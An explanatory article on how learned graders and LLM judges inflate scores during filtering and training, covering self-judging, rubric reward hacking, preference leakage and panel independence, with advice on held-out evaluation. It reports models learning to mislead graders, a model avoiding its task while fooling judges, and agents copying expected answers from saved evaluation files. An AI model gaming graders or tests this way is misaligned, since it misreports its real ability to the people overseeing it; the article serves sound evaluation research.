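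Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, replaced the answer key with a learned grader. They worked on machine translation and used a reference-free version of MetricX. In what they call a Grow step, the current model translates each source sentence many times. Several Improve steps follow, each of which fine-tunes the model on the translations above a threshold, and the threshold rises from one step to the next, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same MetricX model also scored the results. On a German–English dataset, with scores shown out of 100, these were:

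| Training | Average MetricX score |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps each | 83.1 |

Human raters then compared translations from several versions with those of the baseline model, scoring each from 0 to 6. They preferred every version to the baseline, so filtering with MetricX did produce better translations. But they ranked the versions differently from MetricX. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that one Grow step is best by human ratings, even though the MetricX score keeps rising with more steps. They attribute this to the grader becoming less reliable as the model's translations become less like those the grader learned from. They suggest collecting new human ratings between Grow steps and updating the grader, the kind of repeated retraining that Gao and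 colleagues' formula describes.

MetricX also could not measure further improvement after three Improve steps, because the best of 200 translations already received the highest possible score, above that of the human reference translations.

Reinforcement learning on the same dataset gave a clearer warning sign, with BLEU falling by nearly 8 points while the MetricX score rose only from 70.9 to 71.6. BLEU did not change under ReST, which is reassuring but doesn't confirm ReST's much larger gains on MetricX.

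*Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a version of ReST for pass/fail graders. With such a grader, raising the threshold has no effect, because every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same answers. Like STaR, this version fine-tunes the original model in each round to limit how far the trained model drifts from it. Restarting from the original model probably doesn't remove the systematic error that builds up over rounds, because the latest model still generates the new training examples.

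Meta used rejection sampling for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It sampled up to 100 answers per prompt from its 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned on the ones its reward model ranked highest. Meta also trained the smaller models on these selected answers, so they could learn errors of the large model that the reward model had missed. In later versions, Meta added reinforcement learning after the rejection sampling.

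The report treats the gap between the highest and the median reward among the samples as the potential gain from rejection sampling, but only part of that gain in score is a gain in quality. Meta also used the highest reward to compare sampling temperatures, which control how varied the answers are. More varied samples can include more good answers, but they also create more chances for a large scoring error.

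### A judge that passes 94% when 20% are right

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the grader's score rises without any improvement in the model. Zhou had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answer school mathematics questions from GSM8K four times each, then judge its own answers without seeing an answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to make the accepted ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions, using both the judge and an answer key not used in training.

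The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The pass rate has two sources. If A is accuracy, t is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f is its false-positive rate, then:

pass rate = A × t + (1 − A) × f

Before training, 20.9% of the model's answers were right. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so the pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Training left the model's accuracy and the judge's acceptance rate for right answers almost unchanged, but it raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers, to 90.6% in the run with the smallest effect.

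Subtracting accuracy gives the gap between the judge and the truth:

gap = (1 − A) × f − A × (1 − t) ≤ 1 − A

The limit of 1 − A follows from arithmetic, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, though Zhou presents it as a prediction that experiments can test. A developer can still use it to find the most a judge could overstate accuracy. Here that maximum was 79 points, and the gap after training was 73.5.

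The judge overstated accuracy by 51 points before training, which accounts for most of that gap. The inflation is therefore only about 23 points, the sum of the 22-point rise in the pass rate and the 0.7-point fall in accuracy.

The model was judging its own answers, so it might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou used the untrained model to judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a smaller set of 128 questions, the untrained model's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. They were also shorter on average and neatly structured, with errors in the arithmetic. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers from after training, so a panel of judges may not solve the problem.

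Zhou also repeated the training with the same method and data but rewarded exact agreement with the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap changed by less than one point. The training method alone therefore doesn't cause the inflation.

Selection without training can have a similar effect. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and judge its own programs. With one program per problem, the share that passed the judge was 20 points higher than the share that passed hidden unit tests. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points. About 88% of the chosen programs passed the judge, but only 29% passed the tests, compared with 27% without selection.

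This is worse than the simple pass/fail calculation predicts. If every problem were equally hard, a judge with these error rates would have raised the share of correct programs to more than 40%. The result is probably lower because some problems are much harder than others. When all 16 programs for a problem are wrong, more samples only give the judge more chances to accept a wrong one.

The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs and picked the best of 16, its scores understated the true pass rate by 11 points under strict instructions and overstated it by 72 points under lenient ones.

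### Making the judge answer first

Zhou reduces false positives by having the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain left the false-positive rate at 71.9%. Making it commit to its own answer first reduced the rate to 1.2%. The judge could see the model's answer throughout in both cases.

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as the judge, so the limit is 7%. The judge that was told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, ten times that limit, so it cannot have been working independently. When Zhou hid the model's answer entirely, the judge's false-positive rate on the full test set was also about 1%, and it still accepted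 97% of right answers.

Zhou then used this stricter judge as the reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, before or after training. This prevented a false gain, but accuracy didn't improve.

The remedy depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. In the programming experiment, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 37.8 to 22.7 points. The gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points, because most of that judge's solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't yet work for essays or medical advice.

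The main result comes from an artificial setting, in which Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by requiring a rigid answer format and switching off its step-by-step reasoning mode. This is why the same model could solve 93% of the problems as a judge but only 21% as the model in training. A developer with a judge this capable could use its answers as an answer key, or let the model in training reason step by step. The experiment shows what can happen when a model is wrong most of the time, without measuring how often this is the case in real pipelines.

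Inflation does not always occur under these conditions. When Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A single run with no inflation is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is safe.

### Rubrics under weak and strong judges

Many developers train models on open-ended questions by having an LLM judge check each answer against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, changing only the judge between runs in each field. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they used only for evaluation. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel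 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge newly credited, meaning those it had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

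| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages are shares of the newly credited criteria, not of the total score, so the exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 10 new criteria at every check. If the model actually meets 15 new criteria early in training, the rate is 40%. If it later meets only five, the rate is 67%. The scores are more direct evidence of inflation. Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. Under the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together.

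Testing the judges before training would have understated the difference between them. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong judge, and nearly four times as many science criteria. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge. The counts before and during training use slightly different rules, but one would expect the gap to widen if training favors the answers that a judge overrates.

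Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept most or all of its gains to the end. The team ran each configuration only once, but the exploitation rate rose by a similar amount when they repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge and models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

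Both judges gave credit wrongly in similar ways. In about a third of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another third, the answer only implied or left out what was credited. In the rest, the answer was about the right topic but didn't make the specific point.

A stronger judge didn't solve every problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel of three judges used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, it rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

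About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other faults. The model learned to write answers almost three times as long, with more claims and more false claims. If a developer replaces the judge but keeps the rubric, the rubric's omissions will remain.

It is less certain how much worse the trained model really was. In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they count heavily against this model. No people rated the answers, and the model's HealthBench score had gone up.

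### When the score stays close to the truth

Zhou's other experiments include settings with much smaller gaps. In this table, the gaps are in percentage points after training:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
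| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

TruthfulQA is a test of factual questions that many people get wrong. With full reasoning, the gap on the mathematics questions was small because the model made few mistakes. After training, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so with the same judge the gap could be much larger on harder questions.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its judge, which has about 26 billion parameters, estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and this estimate is the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted the estimates using 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then used the judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. They also logged whether each training answer was actually correct, but did not use this in the reward.

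The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the judge didn't inflate the score. On MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems graded with an answer key, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. A model trained with an answer key as its reward reached 76.9%, and one trained with random rewards reached 72.8%. The judge's reward was therefore about as useful for training as an answer key.

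In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model usually got wrong, and there the reward did exceed the model's actual accuracy. The judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers it judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout training, so there was no sign that its overestimate was growing. The model improved to 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the same problems with the answer key.

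High accuracy prevents a large gap, but this second experiment shows that a model with low accuracy won't always have one. Agnihotri and Kapoor's model was 17% accurate, which left their judge slightly more room to overstate the results than Zhou's had, yet the gap was 11 points instead of 73.5. The most obvious difference is the judge. Theirs was about 15 times the size of the model it graded and accepted about a tenth of wrong answers. Zhou's was the same model that wrote the answers, and it accepted about two thirds of wrong answers before training began.

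Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation, because only the judge changed. But Zhou's results show that being able to solve a problem isn't enough to make a model a reliable judge of answers to it. Qwen3-4B could solve nearly all of the problems it was judging, but still accepted most wrong answers until Zhou made it produce its own answer first.

Calibration probably wasn't the decisive factor. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a model with a more conventional judge built on the same underlying model. Its probabilities were less accurate, but they were also too low, by 9 to 13 points. Agnihotri and Kapoor built the main judge themselves and ran each experiment once, for at most 100 steps, with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Longer runs might have exposed errors that these did not.

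Zhou estimates the risk before training by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong, which gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. This estimate correctly ranked Zhou's settings by how severe the problem became, but it can't predict how far training will raise the false-positive rate. Zhou tested three sizes of Qwen3 as their own judges. The 8-billion-parameter model was the strictest at first, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but after training it accepted 93%, more than either of the others.

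## Checking whether a second grader is independent enough

A second grader can expose the filtering grader's mistakes only if it makes different ones. In the normal model, the inflation that remains in the second grader's score is proportional to ρ, the correlation between the two graders' errors. The graders' histories can give a first idea of ρ, and running both graders on the trained model's outputs and checking the results against a reference measure can give a better one. It makes sense to check the histories first because doing so takes almost no effort and can rule a grader out. They can't prove that a grader is independent, because developers rarely disclose all of a model's training data, and graders with no known connection can still make the same mistakes.

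### Tracing the graders' history

Two graders are most closely connected when they are the same model, even if they have different instructions. They are almost as close when developers built one from the other or trained it on the other's outputs. Training on outputs is common because a large model's verdicts are a cheap source of training data for small judges. Models from one family, such as different versions of GPT, usually share some training data and methods. Reward models built on unrelated language models can still share preference data, and may then learn the same mistakes from its labels. Two unrelated judges may also use the same rubric, and then both will miss whatever it leaves out.

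In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much some of these connections matter. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers. This produced three "students" from each smaller model. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

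For two students A and B, and the two large models that taught them, the leakage score is:

leakage score = ½ × [(W_A − M_A)/M_A + (W_B − M_B)/M_B]

W_A is student A's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and M_A is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. W_B and M_B are the same quantities for student B. Suppose A beats B in 60% of contests according to A's teacher and in 40% according to B's teacher. A's average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that. The same is true of B, so the leakage score is 20%. For evenly matched students, the score equals the difference between a student's win rates under the two teachers.

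| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |

The scores near zero don't show that Llama is a safe judge of a model trained on GPT-4o's answers. The leakage score compares the judges only with each other, so it is also zero when both overrate the same student by the same amount. GPT-4o and Llama each disagreed strongly with Gemini but hardly at all with each other, which suggests that they favor similar answers. If so, Llama would be a poor choice for checking GPT-4o. The score also can't show which of two disagreeing judges is closer to the truth, because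 nobody measured the quality of the answers separately.

The researchers then varied the connection between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Connection between judge and data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
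| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A similar version from the judge's family wrote the data | 8.9% |
| A more distant version from the judge's family wrote the data | 2.8% |

The judge's preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of training, so a developer has to look further back than the model that directly produced the data. The low figure for distant relatives is less reassuring than it looks, because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are much weaker than the others. A judge that often can't tell which answer is better will give win rates close to 50%, which lowers the leakage score regardless of the judge's preferences.

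When Li and colleagues replaced part of the data with answers by people or other models, the leakage fell roughly in proportion to the share of original data that remained. There was no threshold below which it disappeared.

### Choosing answers instead of writing them

In those experiments, the related model wrote the training data, so every sentence could carry its style. A grader that only filters answers another model wrote should pass on its preferences less strongly.

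Another experiment in *Preference Leakage* is closer to filtering. The researchers first trained the student on answers written by people. They then had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better of two responses to each prompt, and trained the student to prefer it. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the large models wrote the training answers. When the researchers only put four of a large model's answers in the student's prompt as examples, without training on them, the score was −2.7%.

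The 5.2% probably understates the effect a stricter filter could have, because the experiment had only one round and selected weakly, choosing the better of two answers. In the normal model, that raises the score by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. The experiment also changed the training method and the starting model along with the large model's role, so the difference between 23.6% and 5.2% isn't due only to the switch from writing answers to choosing them.

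Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost as large an effect. But for Llama and Gemini, the score fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change.

Rewriting the answers and grading them again therefore takes little work and can show whether a grader is responding to style, but it doesn't make the grader accurate. In a separate test against human preferences, Li and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from models related to it with how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after.

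Asking a judge whether an answer came from a related model doesn't help either. The three large models did little better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers, and often worse. Yet the answers clearly carried traces of the teachers, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified the right one 82.4% of the time.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Many developers replace a single evaluating grader with a panel, expecting the members' mistakes to cancel out. If n graders' errors all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error in their average has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. A panel of m fully independent graders would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

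effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine graders count as nine independent votes when ρ = 0, but as only one when ρ = 1. For any ρ above zero, the effective number of votes never exceeds 1/ρ, however many graders join the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine LLM judges from seven families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was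 right about 94% of the time.

Agreement within the panel was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Disagreement among the human annotators explains only a little of the result. They disagreed about many of these items, and when the majority's label is doubtful, all nine judges can appear to make the same mistake. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed labels.

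Choosing judges from different families made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell to 1.9 independent votes, apparently because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Family mattered more on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.11 higher for judges from the same family.

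Even much larger panels are worth little more. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes on the same kind of task. By a measure of how varied the judges' errors were, the figure was as high as 6.5, so a panel's effective size depends on what it is used for. They also found that replacing at most two judges in a small panel of the most accurate ones with less accurate but less redundant judges made the errors more varied and slightly improved the panel's accuracy.

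A panel with few effective votes can still be very accurate if its members are accurate. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product descriptions in four languages. The 21 configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority matched the final labels for 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single configuration did better. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted the original label without review whenever the panel agreed with it. An expert checked 400 of those labels and found 12 wrong. Panels of three judges were more accurate when each judge came from a different model family (91.8%) than when all three came from one family with different prompts (89.9%).

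The number of effective votes is the wrong measure for selection bias, because it reflects how much averaging reduces the panel's overall error, while inflation depends on how closely that error follows the filtering grader's. In the running example, a second grader whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the filtering grader's overstated the gain by 0.32. A panel that averages nine such graders also overstates it by 0.32, because the inflation in an average score is the average of its members' inflation. A developer can reduce the bias by replacing panel members with graders whose errors are less like the filtering grader's, whereas adding more graders like the existing ones only makes the result more precise.

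### Shared errors that the scores cannot reveal

It might seem that comparing enough graders would eventually show which errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it can't. Suppose the error of each of n graders is the sum of a part C that all of them share and a separate part U that differs from grader to grader. Then:

variance of the panel's average error = Var(C) + Var(U)/n

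average disagreement within the panel = (n − 1)/n × Var(U)

Disagreement here is the variance of the graders' scores for one answer. The shared error C isn't in the second equation, so disagreement reflects only the graders' separate errors. Averaging shrinks those errors but not C. A panel can therefore agree closely and be badly wrong, or disagree a lot and have an accurate average.

No statistic calculated from the judges' scores alone can reveal a bias they all share. Suppose five judges all give a long answer 8 points and a short one 6. The long answer may really be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and all five judges may overrate long answers by two points. The scores are identical in both cases. More generally, adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. Detecting a shared bias therefore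 requires information from outside the panel, such as an answer key or human ratings.

Errors in the outside information can also make graders look less independent than they are. If a developer estimates each grader's error by subtracting a human rating from its score, any random error in the rating enters every estimate and looks like an error the graders share. For example, suppose two graders have independent errors, each with a variance of 0.36, and the ratings have an error variance of 0.18. The estimated errors will have a correlation of 0.18/0.54, or 0.33, although the true correlation is zero.

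Afrin and Shihab remove this effect by using two reference measures. A developer can subtract one person's ratings from the filtering grader's scores and a second person's ratings from the other grader's scores, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of differences across answers to the same prompt. The raters' random errors cancel out if they are independent of each other and of the graders' errors. If people and graders all overrate long answers, the method fails in the opposite direction and hides the shared error. The method works best when the two reference measures differ in kind, such as an exact checker and a human rating.

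Two LLM judges are a poor pair of reference measures for open-ended work. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. With so little agreement, an estimate of shared error would depend heavily on which judge was the reference.

Averaging is still worthwhile when the panel does the selecting. In a test on math problems with 32 answers each, selecting by the average score of five graders instead of the score of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also reduced how much the winning score overstated quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores chose clearly better answers than the plain average. The test had only 120 prompts, and only 3% of the model's answers were correct.

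### Testing both graders on the same outputs

If the graders only accept or reject answers, a developer can test for shared errors without computing covariances. The developer can collect answers from the untrained model that the reference measure marks as wrong, then separate those the filtering grader accepted from those it rejected. If the second grader accepts 30% of the previously accepted answers and 10% of the previously rejected ones, it tends to miss the same errors as the filtering grader. If the two rates are about equal, there is little sign of a shared error.

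The next step is to repeat the check on the trained model's answers to new prompts. Training favors the mistakes that the filtering grader misses, so a mistake that both graders miss can become common even if it was rare before training. Suppose the second grader, which had no part in training, accepts 20% of the untrained model's wrong answers and 35% of the trained model's. Unless the trained model makes far fewer mistakes, some of the gain in the second grader's scores will come from accepting more wrong answers.

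For the trained model, the second grader's false-positive rate is a better guide than the correlation between the graders. After training, the filtering grader may accept nearly every wrong answer, as Zhou's judge did on school mathematics. Its verdicts then barely vary, so their correlation with the second grader's verdicts can fall toward zero even when both graders miss more errors than they did before training.

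The same comparison is also useful for right answers, broken down by question type, because graders can share a tendency to reject right answers, as the five judges did with the capitals of former states.

### Regrading with an outside judge

Few published studies run all these checks, but some have taken a model trained with one judge and regraded its answers with a judge from another family. In the most informative of these, *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, changing the judge that supplied the reward from run to run. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench. Because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, they also had GLM-5.3-Flash, from an unrelated family, score the same answers.

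| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 34.68 | 32.18 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek | 36.35 | 35.45 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |

Every model scored lower with GLM, but GLM may be a stricter grader, so a uniform drop would not show whether GPT-4o-mini had inflated its scores. The drops were uneven, however. The two models trained with a single GPT judge lost 3.1 and 5.1 points, while those trained with any other single judge lost between 0.7 and 2.0. GPT-4o-mini seems to have overrated models that had learned to score well with judges from its own family.

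The table leaves out the untrained model, so the inflation has to be estimated. The untrained model scored 25.7 under GPT-4o-mini, so training with GPT-4o raised the score by about 7.8 points. If switching to GLM would have lowered the untrained model's score by the average drop for the three models trained with other single judges, about 3.8 of those 7.8 points were inflation. The same calculation for the model trained with GPT-4o-mini gives 1.8 out of 8.2. These are rough figures from single training runs, and they leave out any error that GLM shares with GPT-4o-mini.

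Even so, a developer who trusted GPT-4o-mini would have got most of the ranking right. Both judges ranked the same model first and the model trained with Gemini last. The worst mistake would have been to choose GPT-4o-mini over DeepSeek as a training judge. GPT-4o-mini scored the two models almost equally, but GLM scored the one trained with DeepSeek 2.35 points higher. The sizes of the leads were also unreliable. The model trained with GPT-4o led the one trained with Gemini by 3.9 points under GPT-4o-mini but by only 0.02 under GLM.

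Judge family alone doesn't explain the results for the models trained with two judges. The model trained with Gemini and DeepSeek lost 2.5 points, even though its training used no GPT judge. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek lost only 0.9, perhaps because its training excluded answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed. In similar runs, GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to over 99% of the excluded answers. The rule would therefore have removed many cases where GPT-4o-mini alone was lenient, but not errors that both judges made.

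Changing the judge can also make the gain look larger. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) automatically rewrote the prompts of an AI agent that writes reports with citations. The agent, the model that rewrote the prompts and the judges that scored the reports all came from OpenAI. On 12 new tasks, scores from the OpenAI judges rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose by 0.129.

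Twelve tasks are too few to show that the true gain was larger. If they varied as much as the 500 tasks in the main test, the average gain over the 12 would have a standard error of about 0.09. The result counts against a large bias toward the OpenAI judges' tastes, and there are other reasons to expect little bias. The search produced only seven versions of the prompts, so selection was weak, and it changed only the prompts, not the model's weights. One of the OpenAI judges was also strict. When checked against one person's labels, it made ten mistakes about whether a source was relevant, and in all ten it withheld credit.

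### When the second judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two further judges did not detect that a model had stopped doing its task. The researchers treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference and used its scores to train small judges, which then supplied the reward for training other models. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring.

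The judges that scored immediately showed the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's score rose nearly to its maximum while gpt-oss-120b's score eventually fell. A developer watching both scores would have noticed the problem. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, which would count as a real improvement under the usual test.

The researchers read roughly 100 outputs from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that it had learned to avoid the task and write text that misled the grader. Every output they read did this. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about the pattern, but it still gave the outputs high scores.

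The same model then scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 judges this benchmark by comparing each answer with one from another model. A developer might reasonably take the different judge, the different prompts, and the use of comparisons instead of scores out of nine as signs of independence. The model scored only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult technical prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared answers scored 86.2% on them.

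The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from an unrelated developer would also have given inflated scores. It does suggest that the connection through training mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores without its reasoning, the models trained with those judges scored well with them but no longer got inflated scores from gpt-oss-120b.

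An ordinary agreement test would barely have distinguished the two kinds of reasoning judge. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the reasoning scored 85.9, and the one trained without it scored 85.1. The difference appeared only in the outputs of the models they trained, so a test for shared errors has to include those outputs. There was also a visible warning during training, when gpt-oss-120b's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Reading a handful of outputs at that point would have shown what was wrong.

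### When a different family is enough

Using a judge from another model family mainly protects against bias toward one family's style and formatting. It is probably enough when the pipeline selects mildly, the second judge can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and the aim is to rank models or confirm a large gain. The HealthBench regrading is a good example, because the outside judge exposed a bias that the original judge could not have shown. The developer should still read some outputs and check that the second judge accepts no more wrong answers after training than before.

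A second judge isn't enough when both judges were derived from the same model or use the same incomplete rubric. It also doesn't help much when the questions are too hard for both, because making it commit to its own answer before grading works only if it can solve the problem. In these cases the evaluation needs a grader that works differently, such as an answer key, a thorough test suite or human experts.

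The evaluating grader needs to be independent, but choosing the training grader for independence may be a bad idea. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can work much worse when the reward model comes from a different lineage than the model being trained. The paper measured how well the training worked, so this result doesn't show that reward models overrate outputs from their own base model. But a developer who follows the paper's advice will train with a closely related grader and will need a less closely related one to report the score.

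## Building the held-out evaluation

A team can only hold out a grader that it hasn't used yet, so most of the work comes before the filtering starts.

### What to settle before filtering

The team should first write down the target quality precisely enough that someone could use the description to show that a grader is wrong. "Correct according to the source document, and no longer than the question needs" is precise enough, but "high quality" isn't. The team should also write down what the model must not lose. A team that had written "still answers the questions it could answer before" would have had a reason to look for the refusals about former states' capitals, which didn't show up in the average scores.

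The team then chooses a reference measure and sets aside graders and questions. It records each reserved grader's exact version and instructions, because developers change hosted models, and uses the grader only for this evaluation. The team should split the questions by source document so that near-duplicates don't end up in both the training and held-out sets.

Held-out material is harder to protect when the model can open files. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and an LLM judge scores the results. In early runs, the agents under test found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers from them, scoring 100% on 47 contract-review cases. Without those files or any tools to open files, they scored 68.1%.

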